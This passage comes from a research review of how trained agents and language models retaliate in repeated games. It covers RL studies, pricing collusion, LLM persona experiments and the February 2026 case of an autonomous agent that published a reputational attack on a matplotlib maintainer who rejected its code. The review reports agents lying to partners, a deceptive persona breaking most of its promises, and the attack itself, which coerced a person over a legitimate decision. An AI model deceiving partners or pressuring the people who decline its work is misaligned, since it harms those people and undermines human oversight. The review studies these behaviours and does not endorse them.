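| Trust-and-Split, a copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Trust-and-Split, a cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Trust-and-Split, a defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Two defectors earn 82.5 points each in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split. Against a defector, the trained agents earned only 0.5 and 1.3 points less than this, while cooperators earned 14.2 and 10 points less. The trained agents were therefore very hard to exploit by the definition used here. Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to beat these agents, but it learned to cooperate instead. The same training did teach an agent to exploit a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, partly by falsely telling it that scissors beat rock.

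The agents also took advantage of partners that always cooperated. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight training runs failed and ended in constant defection, which affects the averages. If those runs scored what other defectors scored, the other six averaged about 43 points to the cooperator's 44 in Trust-and-Split, so they gained no net advantage. In Split No-Comm, they averaged about 131 points to the cooperator's 114, while two cooperators would have earned 127.5 each. The successful agents in that game still seem to have exploited partners that had done nothing to them, leaving those partners about 13 points a round worse off than under mutual cooperation.

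### How long and how severely they retaliated

The first version of the paper described the agent in Split No-Comm as having learned grim trigger and included a four-round transcript. Both players cooperated in round 1, and the partner defected in round 2. The agent then defected in rounds 3 and 4, although the partner had gone back to cooperating, and the caption stated that the agent continued to defect.

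The revised version no longer mentions grim trigger. Its example opens the same way, but the agent cooperates again after round 4, and Piche and colleagues call the behavior tit-for-tat. They use the name loosely, because tit-for-tat would have stopped retaliating after round 3. In their prisoner's dilemma example, where a researcher played the partner, the agent did stop after one round. In their Trust-and-Split example, the agent defected in round 7 after the partner had defected, and was cooperating again by round 9.

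The change removes the clearest sign that these agents learned endless retaliation. But even a short punishment can be severe. In the Split No-Comm transcript, the partner defected by asking for ten balls that were worth 1 point each to it and 10 points each to the agent. The agent had asked for all ten too, so each got five. The partner gained 5 points and the agent lost 50. When the agent retaliated in the same way, it gained 5 points a round and the partner lost 50. A defection in Trust-and-Split can have the same effects if a player with the losing hand claims all the coins.

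The next table compares the partner's gain from one defection with its loss from the retaliation, discounted at the rate used in training. It assumes that the partner cooperates throughout the retaliation.

| Game and length of retaliation | Gain from defecting | Loss from retaliation | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Trust-and-Split, one round | 5 | 48 | 10 |
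| Split No-Comm, two rounds | 5 | 86 | 17 |
| Split No-Comm, to the end of the game | 5 | 256 | 51 |

One round of retaliation is proportionate to the harm done by the offence in all three games, and two rounds do about twice that harm. Compared with the minimum needed to deter defection, retaliation is only slightly excessive in the prisoner's dilemma but grossly excessive in the other two games, even without grim trigger. A similar response can be close to the minimum in one game and many times the minimum in another because the games differ in how much a defector gains from the harm it does.

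A milder punishment was available in Split No-Comm. If the agent had asked for one of the ten items that its partner valued more, the partner would have lost about 9 points, or 8 after discounting, which is enough to outweigh a gain of 5. The agent asked for all ten, but that does not make it vengeful, because the harsher response also earned it 5 points instead of about 1.

The rough calculation with the bracket also fits the longer retaliation in Split No-Comm. When an offence loses the agent 50 points and retaliation earns back only 5 a round, the bracket would stay negative for seven rounds, compared with two in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents in the examples stopped retaliating sooner than this in both games, but they retaliated longer in Split No-Comm, as the calculation predicts. Researchers could test this explanation by lowering γ in the added term alone and checking whether retaliation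 became shorter.

All of this depends on single transcripts, which Piche and colleagues offer as illustrations. They measured average scores against partners that always cooperated, always defected or were learning. They did not test a partner that defects once and then cooperates, which would distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, or count how many rounds retaliation lasted across many games. Their games also contained no accidental defections. In Trust-and-Split, a player with the winning hand claims all the coins whether it is cooperating or retaliating, so about half of the rounds could not show whether it had returned to cooperation.

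In the original study, Duque and colleagues tested much smaller networks more systematically. They measured how often agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, averaged over ten training runs. The agents played much like tit-for-tat, including after rounds in which they had defected and their partner had cooperated. An agent playing grim trigger would have kept defecting after those rounds.

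They also tested the method in Commons Harvest, a video game in which seven players pick apples that grow back only if enough are left nearby. Five copies of their best agent kept more bushes alive than copies trained in the ordinary way, even though two exploiters were picking alongside them. The agents scored 1.63 on average, and no other method scored above 0.94. It is unclear from the scores whether the agents held the exploiters back by punishing them or just managed the apples better.

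These experiments come closer than any others to testing whether resistance to exploitation brings excessive retaliation, but they can't isolate the cause. When Piche and colleagues removed the added term, the agents stopped both cooperating and retaliating, and ended up defecting against everyone. Cooperation, resistance and retaliation all came from the same term, so the comparison doesn't show whether more resistance would have made retaliation harsher. The comparison also covers only one kind of model. When the researchers tried the method on another, Olmo3 7B Instruct, in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

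### Punishment by agents trained only for their own reward

Other agents have learned to harm one another without any training aimed at exploitation. In an early example, Leibo and colleagues (2017) had two agents collect apples in a simple video game where each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. Firing earned no direct reward, but agents learned to do it often when apples were scarce and seldom when they were plentiful. They fired to remove a competitor, which is aggression but not retaliation, since the target need not have done anything first.

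Learned retaliation appears more clearly in studies of pricing. In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, two or more simulated sellers repeatedly set prices, and each learned only from its own profit. They settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the others cut theirs too. The resulting price war made the first cut unprofitable, and prices gradually returned to the higher level.

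*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) compares this behavior to what the economist Dilip Abreu called a simple penal code. Such a code consists of a normal course of play and a punishment for each player who departs from it. It is stable if no player can gain by departing from either the normal course or the punishments. This condition sets a minimum for the punishment but no maximum, so the theory does not explain why the sellers' price wars ended. The sellers probably learned to end them, because long price wars would have lowered every participant's profits.

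Sivachandran and Paleja also measured how much an agent's behavior changes after a rival defects. Their measure is 0 if the agent acts the same way whether or not the rival defects, and 1 if its actions in the two cases never overlap. They penalized this difference in training and gave the agents invented memories of price cuts that went unpunished. Together, these changes reduced a collusion index from 0.88 to about 0.003, where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means full monopoly profits. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented memories alone barely reduced it.

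The measure detects whether an agent retaliates, but not how severely. A tit-for-tat player scores 1 because it defects after every defection and at no other time. A grim-trigger player that has already been provoked defects whatever its partner did last, so it could score 0 for the rest of the match. The penalty also discourages all retaliation, including proportionate retaliation. That makes sense when cooperation between sellers raises prices for customers, but an agent that never retaliates would be easy to exploit in other settings.

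Agents that learn from their own reward do not always learn to defect constantly in the prisoner's dilemma. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) cites a study by Bertrand and colleagues that identified conditions under which Q-learning agents in self-play move toward win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that retaliates for only one round.

Koulouris and Campajola's experiment gives the most detailed measurements of a learned punishment. Two trading agents each had 100 units of the same asset to sell over ten steps. Every sale lowered the price for both. They would do best together by selling at an even pace, but each had an incentive to sell early. The researchers trained ten pairs for 40,000 episodes, rewarding each agent only for its own result. All ten pairs did better than two competitive traders in a Nash equilibrium but worse than two that sold evenly.

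To find a tempting deviation, the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the usual selling schedule. They then forced one of the original agents to begin with the new agent's first sale and let it choose freely afterward. Its partner, which could see only the price and not the sale, responded by selling slightly more than usual in steps 2 to 5 and less later on. The extra early sales lowered the price while the deviating agent still had a lot to sell.

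In all 10,000 paired comparisons, the deviating agent lost more from this response than it would have gained from the deviation if its partner had kept to the usual schedule. On average, the partner did about as well by responding as by keeping to that schedule. Some of the other selling plans the researchers sampled would have earned the partner more and harmed the deviating agent less.

The response was therefore more than the minimum deterrent in the strict sense, but that alone makes it only slightly worse than tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison also doesn't show whether the gentler plans would still have worked as deterrents. The extra selling lasted four steps, but it had to end because each agent had to sell exactly 100 units, and selling more early left less to sell later.

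The agents may have given up some profit to do a partner more harm because training stopped before they found the best response. This is a simpler explanation than vengefulness, since the training rewarded each agent only for its own result. The agents also remembered nothing from one episode to the next, so a punishment could deter future deviations only by changing what the partner learned.

During training, similar deviations became more common until about episode 18,000 and then declined, as did the extra selling that followed them. Koulouris and Campajola take this as a sign that punishment was teaching the agents not to deviate. But they also reduced the randomness of the agents' actions over the first 30,000 episodes, which alone could have made deviations rarer. They tested only one kind of deviation, and almost no other price movements could hide it or be mistaken for it. In a real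 market, an agent that responded to every unexpected price drop by selling more might punish partners who had not deviated.

The pricing and trading results show that selection for reward can produce punishment, even when nobody selects for resistance to exploitation. Neither study varied how much exploitation the agents faced, so the results are not evidence that resistance makes punishment harsher. The severe retaliation in Split No-Comm may also have come from ordinary selection for reward, since taking everything also earned the most reward. None of these agents was rewarded for outscoring its partner, so the results don't test Hammond and colleagues' warning about competitive training.

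### Training the punishment directly

In most of these games, retaliation increased the agent's reward or reduced it only a little. When punishing reduces an agent's own reward, ordinary learners often fail to use it well. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, gave agents a separate punishment and built in rules for when and how strongly to use it.

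Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. It treats the more harmful actions as defections and punishes them in proportion to how harmful they are. It also checks whether defections become less frequent, and if they don't, it punishes less often to avoid losing reward on punishments that have no effect.

The researchers tested graded punishment in a public goods game in which five players can each contribute up to 1 point and the pot triples. The agents applied full-strength punishment to a player who contributed nothing, 79 percent to one who contributed 0.1 and 70 percent to one who contributed 0.2, and they did not punish full contributors. The punishments closely matched the size of the offence, but the researchers designed this into the method, so the result doesn't show that agents would discover proportionate punishment on their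 own.

The researchers also chose the overall level of punishment. A player who contributes 1 point gets 0.6 of it back, and so gains 0.4 by contributing nothing. If all four others punish, a fine of just over 0.1 from each should be enough to deter this. In the experiments, fines of 0.2 worked only when punishers lost fairly little by imposing them, while fines of 0.3 worked at every level of punisher loss tested. Punishment was graded to the offence, but the standard fine was 0.7, seven times the theoretical minimum. Four such fines take 2.8 points from an offender who gained 0.4.

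The results suggest that learners may need two or three times the punishment that would deter a partner who could calculate the consequences. A learner has to discover from experience that defecting leaves it worse off, and a barely sufficient penalty is hard to detect among the other changes in its reward. If this holds generally, developers have some reason to exceed the minimum deterrent while partners are still learning, but not afterward.

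Tang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed in four more complex games. Without a trained network to identify defections, cooperation collapsed. When all the agents used the method, it made almost no difference whether they punished every defection or cut back when punishment failed, because they soon stopped defecting. The difference appeared only against partners programmed to defect forever. The version that always punished kept losing reward by punishing them, while the adaptive version gradually stopped. A developer who tested each version only against copies of itself would have missed this difference.

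The researchers compared their method with others that reward agents for punishing, including CNM, which is meant to enforce norms that a group agrees on. In a game where two agents collect coins and can take each other's, the CNM agents learned to punish every action, including harmless ones. They earned their reward from punishing and never learned to collect the coins.

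## Language models in repeated games and one deployed agent that retaliated

Unlike simple learners such as the CNM agents, whose behavior comes entirely from their rewards, a language model starts with many habits. It has been trained on countless accounts of people forgiving and taking revenge, and its developers have usually trained it further to be a helpful assistant. Researchers have put such models into repeated games without training them on the games, so their play shows what training to resist exploitation would start from.

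### One defection against GPT-4

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had three OpenAI models play ten-round games against one another and against simple programs. The prompts gave the payoffs and the match history, and labeled the two moves F and J to make the prisoner's dilemma harder to recognize. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2025, and GPT-4, the strongest model tested, is now several generations old.

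One of the programs defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The result stayed the same when the researchers reordered the options, relabeled them, or described the payoffs as dollars or coins instead of points.

This looks like grim trigger. With the usual payoffs, a partner treated this way would gain 2 points from its defection and lose 27 to the response. But GPT-4 would also collect 5 points a round from a partner that had gone back to cooperating, so it may have been exploiting the partner rather than retaliating. In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and then always cooperate, and GPT-4 defected in every round. Constant defection scores highest against a partner that never retaliates, so a player could choose it without any aim of retaliating. The researchers also told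 GPT-4 when the match would end, which gives a player trying to maximize its score a reason to defect throughout.

When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3, after a single round of retaliation. Exploitation doesn't fully explain this behavior, because a partner that makes mistakes is just as easy to exploit as one that doesn't. GPT-4's response also depended partly on how it interpreted the defection. People, too, are more lenient when they know the other player can make mistakes.

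*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) found the same difficulty in recovering from a breakdown. The experiment told GPT-4 to play either a selfish character or one concerned with fairness. Two fair players cooperated almost all the time, but cooperation fell below 20 percent when a fair player met a selfish one. Once both players had defected, neither character was likely to return to cooperation. Telling the model to care about fairness did not make it more forgiving, as the fair character was slightly less likely than the selfish one to cooperate after its partner defected.

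### Messages between two retaliators

The program that Akata and colleagues used always cooperated after its one defection, so GPT-4 could have restored mutual cooperation just by cooperating again. Cooperation is harder to restore between two retaliators because each waits for the other to cooperate first. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied this case with Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google.

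Two copies of the model played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. In each round, a player's move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed. The prompt included a note that players could occasionally take unintended actions. It also gave a 70 percent chance of another round instead of the actual length of the match.

Each agent had one of three personas, which are short descriptions in the prompt of how it should behave:

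- The neutral persona had no aim beyond its own payoff.
- The benevolent persona cared about its opponent's payoff as much as its own and did not wish to deceive, but would defend its score if the opponent tried to exploit it.
- The deceptive persona cared more about its own payoff and could mislead its opponent if that helped.

For each pairing, the researchers ran 15 games without communication and 15 in which each agent could send its opponent one sentence per round. To identify the agents' strategies, they replayed every game and checked which of many known strategies would have matched each agent's moves most often.

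Without messages, the neutral persona's play resembled two harsh variants of tit-for-tat. Two-tits-for-tat retaliates for two rounds after a defection. Hard tit-for-tat defects if its partner has defected in any of the last three rounds. The next table shows how harsh these strategies would be at the odds the agents were given. The middle column assumes the offender goes back to cooperating and no further accidents occur.

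| Strategy | Offender's expected loss for a gain of 2 | Rounds in which it would punish a partner who always means to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.1 | 10% |
| Two-tits-for-tat | 3.6 | 19% |
| Hard tit-for-tat | 4.6 | 27% |
| Grim trigger | 7.0 | Nearly all, in a long match |

If each round has a 30 percent chance of being the last, tit-for-tat barely deters defection, so a cautious player has some reason to be harsher. Hard tit-for-tat still punishes more than twice as much as deterrence requires, and it would punish a well-meaning partner in more than a quarter of rounds. Two players who follow it strictly can rarely escape mutual defection, because each cooperates only after seeing three cooperative moves in a row.

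The replay method does little to tell strategies apart during long feuds, because tit-for-tat, hard tit-for-tat and grim trigger all predict the same move once two agents have settled into mutual defection. How often an agent tries to end a feud is a more direct measure. The neutral persona returned to cooperation after 9 percent of rounds of mutual defection without messages and after 22 percent with them. With messages, its play also came to resemble more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat.

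If two such agents decided independently, at least one would offer peace in about 17 percent of those rounds without messages and 39 percent with them. In the human experiments with accidental defections, people resumed cooperating 18 to 33 percent of the time after cooperation broke down, though the measures differ somewhat. Messages therefore moved the neutral persona's individual rate from well below the human range to its lower end. Some of the refusals may have been sensible if the figures include games against the deceptive persona, which defected almost regardless of what its opponent did.

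Two games between neutral agents show how messages helped. In the game without messages, one agent defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". Each then responded to the other's last move, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. In the game with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this time but hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

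The messages worked because they were mostly true. The neutral persona broke its promises to cooperate about 1 percent of the time, and the benevolent persona never did. The deceptive persona broke its promises about 84 percent of the time, and its messages gave almost no information about what it would do next. Its opponents stopped believing it, and both sides eventually defected.

A partner who receives a false promise has to work out whether the other agent lied or made a mistake. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested whether classifiers could tell the difference in rounds where the deceptive persona had promised to cooperate. A classifier using the agent's written reasoning did no better than chance at identifying planned betrayals. One using the model's internal activations separated them perfectly from accidents, although only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidents. A developer with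 access to the model could therefore learn something about intent that an opponent could not.

Messages changed the benevolent persona's play much less. It intended to cooperate in 28 percent of rounds without messages and 33 percent with them, and its play with messages still most resembled hard tit-for-tat. The persona was told to value its opponent's payoff as highly as its own, but the clause about defending its score may have made it harsher. The researchers did not test the persona without that clause.

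### Which persona takes over

Tirapongprasert and colleagues then asked which persona would spread if successful agents multiplied. They used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a persona becomes more common when it earns more than the population average and less common when it earns less. They report one set of average payoffs without saying whether the agents could communicate, but these fit their result for games with messages.

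| Points per round earned by | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

In a population of neutral agents, a benevolent newcomer earns 2.34 points while the residents earn 2.33, so benevolent agents slowly spread. Once they have taken over, a neutral newcomer earns 1.84 points while the benevolent residents earn 1.90, so neutral agents cannot return. The deceptive persona earns less than the benevolent one against every opponent, so it dies out.

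These margins are small for an analysis based on 15 games per pairing. To allow for chance, the researchers redrew their sample of games 2,000 times and repeated the analysis for each draw. Without messages, a neutral population was stable in 86 percent of the draws, a deceptive one in 26 percent and a benevolent one in 21 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because two types can be stable in the same draw, in which case which one wins depends on the starting mix. With messages, a benevolent population was stable in 70 percent of the draws.

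The payoffs in the games with messages suggest a less friendly outcome than the flow toward benevolent cooperation that Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe. When the two personas meet, the benevolent agent earns half a point a round more than the neutral one, which can happen only if it defects on a cooperating partner more often than the neutral agent does. Two benevolent agents also earn less than two neutral agents (1.90 against 2.33), so the population is worse off after the benevolent persona takes over.

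In both conditions, selection favored a persona whose play resembled hard tit-for-tat. This was the neutral persona in silence and the benevolent one with messages, after the neutral persona had become more forgiving. Stewart and Plotkin's proof likewise implies that to survive competition, a strategy must retaliate more than deterrence alone requires. But the researchers wrote the three personas and didn't include a mild retaliator, which might have done better.

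### When nobody can single out the offender

The same messages had the opposite effect in a four-player game. In each round, an agent could harvest apples for itself or clean up pollution for the group, and if too few agents cleaned, the apples stopped growing. An agent could punish a cheat only by refusing to clean, which also harmed the other players.

| Group | Deceptive agent's points per round, silent | With messages | Each other member's points, silent | With messages |
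|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

In 43 percent of the rounds in which the deceptive agent harvested, it promised to clean, and the others responded by cleaning more. So an agent that retaliated harshly against a single opponent was easy to exploit in a group. A developer who tested it only in pairs would have overestimated how well it protected its user.

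### Paying to punish

Some versions of the public goods game add a second stage to each round, in which players can give up points to punish individual players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gave this option to Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Four agents played ten rounds. In each round, after seeing what each agent had contributed, they could give up 1 token to take 3 from another member.

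Teo found almost no link between how much punishment an agent received in one round and how much it gave in the next. The correlation ranged from −0.13 to 0.12 across the six model sizes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On its face, this suggests the models were not vengeful.

But the agents may not have known that anyone had punished them, in which case they had nothing to retaliate for. The prompt that Teo prints for the punishment decision lists what each member contributed in the current round but no earlier punishments, and it describes punishment as anonymous. The software also recorded a punishment of zero when it could not read an agent's answer. Teo thinks this had little effect on the correlations, but random zeros would tend to weaken them.

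The agents often punished badly. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest model did the reverse. Teo regards the smaller models' pattern as a reflex because it appeared before anyone had been punished, but this was true of only two of the three. In the first round, the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more. The option to punish lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens, whereas in comparable human experiments it raised the average contribution in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20.

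Withholding cooperation also counts as retaliation. In a separate test, Teo told agents how much the other three would contribute and asked how much they would contribute themselves. For every token less that the others gave, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens less, close to what people do. The smallest model in this test, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave only 0.1 to 0.2 tokens less. Teo's study is therefore weak evidence that language models don't retaliate. It mainly shows that these models used a separate punishment poorly.

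Other models also behave unlike people when they can pay to punish. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) of public goods games with costly sanctions. Ordinary language models contributed at rates of 69 to 94 percent, compared with 27 to 63 percent for reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they answer. The reasoning models often argued explicitly for free-riding. They are therefore more likely to exploit others, which is a different fault from punishing too hard.

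*Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that a group of language-model agents proposed in discussion with rules that evolved through selection. In 30 discussions, the agents never proposed that members should give up their own resources to punish one another. They preferred third-party enforcement, always leaving penalties to an overseer or the system itself. Selection did produce a rule that told agents to punish their peers. The comparison concerns whether such a rule appeared, and a peer-punishment rule need not be harsh.

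### A measured response from Gemini

A newer and much stronger model responded with restraint in a market game. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used Google's Gemini Pro to run two firms that each decided how much to produce. Each unit earned less as their total production rose. By round 5, the firms had settled on 3.75 units each, the level that maximized their combined profit.

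In round 6, the researchers made one firm produce 5.625 units, the amount that would earn it the most in that round. The other firm responded by raising its output to 5 units. The researchers then made the first firm cut its output to 2.5 units, which they call an apology, and the other firm immediately returned to 3.75 units.

By the profit formula, the offender gained about 3.5 points by overproducing and reduced its partner's profit by 7. If it had then gone back to 3.75 units, one round of its partner producing 5 units would have reduced its profit by 4.7 points. Just under 4.7 units would have been enough to cancel its gain, so Gemini's response was only slightly more than deterrence required. The response was also milder than the offence, whereas tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma matches it.

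This is a single demonstration, and the apology was unusually generous, because the offender produced a third less than its fair share. Nobody tested whether Gemini would have resumed cooperation if the offender had only gone back to 3.75 units or apologized in a message. The agents' restraint may also have come partly from the researchers' prompt. For a related game, Yao and colleagues print a prompt that tells the agent to match a cooperative opponent and to punish exploitation in the next round, and the market agents may have had similar instructions.

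Yao and colleagues also studied the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they stop punishing in the last round because punishment can no longer do any good. Such reasoning would fit an agent that punishes only to deter, not a vengeful one. But in the example they give of a final round, the opponent had been cooperating, so the agent had nothing to avenge. A proper test would have the opponent defect just before the end.

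### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, gave small models from three companies identical prompts and entered them in evolutionary tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents badly exploited them. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played in only one of the seven tournaments. It was the most willing to restore cooperation after a defection, and still did better than the OpenAI model.

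Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 written explanations of moves, and one of them shows how a model can misread retaliation. A Gemini model was playing against generous tit-for-tat in a game with no accidental moves. On move 4, it explained that it would defect because its opponent had already defected twice and seemed likely to do so again. Generous tit-for-tat defects only in response to a defection, so Gemini must have provoked both defections, and it treated the punishment as hostility.

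After each phase of a tournament, strategies that scored above average gained copies and those that scored below average lost them. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated the OpenAI model and all but one of its other rivals. If developers or customers chose among models this way, they could favor a ruthless one, even though nobody had trained any model to be ruthless.

The same model can also play differently when its settings change. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had four small open models play a version of the prisoner's dilemma in Portuguese, with conversation before each move. Two of the models cooperated in nearly every round. Gemma-3-12B, the model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used, often resembled grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift when its word choice was set to low randomness. With more randomness, it mostly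 resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated throughout.

Those labels are somewhat uncertain, because grim trigger and tit-for-tat produce the same moves until somebody defects, and about 74 percent of rounds in the experiment ended in mutual cooperation. Other studies use labels that would miss harsh retaliation altogether. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognize strategies from a player's moves, but its main training examples did not include grim trigger. They also found that switching between English and Vietnamese sometimes changed the models' behavior as much as switching to a different model.

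The effect of the prompt also depends on the opponent. GPT-4 forgave once it was told about mistakes, but Gemma's prompt mentioned them too, and without messages its neutral persona still seldom forgave. One difference is that GPT-4's opponent kept cooperating while GPT-4 punished it. Gemma's opponent defected in return, so after a few rounds the match history contained many defections that could not be explained as mistakes.

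More recent models are no more consistent across games. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five that announced their moves before making them.

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements in any game | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 99% |

A broken announcement is not retaliation, and it can be harmless. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which saved everyone money. Each model's behavior varied between games, so one game is not enough to call any of them forgiving or vengeful. Whether a model retaliates too harshly probably has to be measured in each kind of situation where people will use it.

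### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, outside any experiment, an AI agent retaliated against Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib. Shambaugh helps decide which outside contributions the project accepts. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through its own online accounts with little supervision. It had submitted a change meant to make matplotlib faster.

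Shambaugh rejected the change. The project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners who wanted to learn. In *12th February 2026*, Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping" and added, "Judge the code, not the coder." In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent complained that he had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

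In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes the post as a 1,100-word attack on his reputation, intended to shame him into accepting the code. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link to its blog without reading his account or the original discussion. The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else, but the first post stayed online.

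The attack was retaliation in the broad sense that the agent harmed Shambaugh in response to something he did. But he had only declined the agent's contribution, as his project's rules required. He had not exploited the agent, so there was no offence to deter and any retaliation was excessive. The post was closer to coercion, because it pressured him to change a legitimate decision.

### How autonomous the agent was

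The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called it a "social experiment". The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and had otherwise sent it only short messages, such as one telling it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally.

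Shambaugh weighed three explanations and put odds on each.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without direction or approval from its operator | 75% |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote the post, or prompted it by hand, while posing as an autonomous agent | 5% |

The timing favors the first explanation. Shambaugh found that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that it published the attack 8 hours in. It produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them, and the posts contained obvious invented facts. The operator's own writing differed from the agent's, including in its spelling mistakes and the shape of its apostrophes.

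The operator could still have ordered the attack with one short message. The only public logs record the agent's actions but not the operator's instructions. The operator remained anonymous and let the agent run for six days after the attack. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but noted that it is also trivial to prompt one to do it. 404 Media pointed out that people had written much of the seemingly autonomous activity on Moltbook, a social network for such agents.

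### The instruction not to back down

The operator also published the agent's persona file, which set out the model's identity in a page of plain English. One entry read "Don't stand down." It added that if the agent was right, it was right, and instructed it not to "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and to push back when necessary.

This is close to an instruction to resist exploitation, and like the definition of robustness that Piche and colleagues use, it sets no upper limit on retaliation. It also leaves the agent to decide what counts as bullying, so an agent that sees a routine rejection as bullying will push back against someone who has done nothing wrong. The file's only general limits were orders not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information.

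The instruction may not have caused the attack, because the file contained several other lines that could have done so. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. The operator also switched between models from several companies, and it is unclear which of them wrote the post. A different model given the same file might not have retaliated.

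The agent may have written the instruction. OpenClaw's default persona file includes an invitation for the agent to update it as it learns who it is, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Some parts of this agent's file have a human's spelling mistakes, while others read as if a language model wrote them. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines and the agent changed or added others. If the agent added the line about not standing down, the same tendencies that led to the attack may have produced it, and removing it might not have prevented the attack.

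To measure the instruction's effect, someone would have to run many copies of the agent with the same model and file, delete the instruction from half of them, reject the code from every copy, and compare how often each group attacked. No such comparison exists for MJ Rathbun. There is also no count of agents with similar instructions that accepted a rejection without retaliating, because those cases don't get reported.

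The closest comparable case Willison mentions is a poor match. In December 2025, agents from a project called AI Village sent well-known programmers unsolicited messages as "acts of kindness". The messages wasted the programmers' time, but nobody had provoked the agents, and the agents were not trying to hurt anyone. Shambaugh wrote in February that he knew of no earlier case of an agent attacking someone's reputation to get its code accepted.

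## Hypotheses for training agents that resist exploitation without excess

Developers could learn what makes agents retaliate too harshly by training many agents and changing one condition at a time, because a single case like the attack on Shambaugh can't show the cause. The research on people suggests which conditions to try first.

### From herders to training runs

| Condition among people | Counterpart in training |
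|---|---|
| Property that is easy to steal | Partners that take advantage of an agent's cooperation |
| No police or courts within reach | No platform that prevents or punishes offences |
| Neighbors who gossip about fights | A record of the agent's conduct that later partners can read |
| Norms that outlast the conditions behind them | Habits that remain after deployment |

The comparison is useful only if training leaves lasting habits, because an agent that adapted fully to each new setting would stop being harsh once harshness stopped benefiting it. Language models seem to keep such habits. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on a larger model's arguments for cooperating in a team version of the prisoner's dilemma. They then put 100 copies into a simulated world where agents need two kinds of food and must trade to survive,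 and told every copy to exploit the others. The trained copies completed a trade in 91.5 percent of their encounters, compared with 21.6 percent for untrained copies with the same instructions.

The same method can also spread defection. When the researchers trained an agent to argue for defecting and placed it among untrained Llama agents, the group's cooperation fell from 62 to 13 percent.

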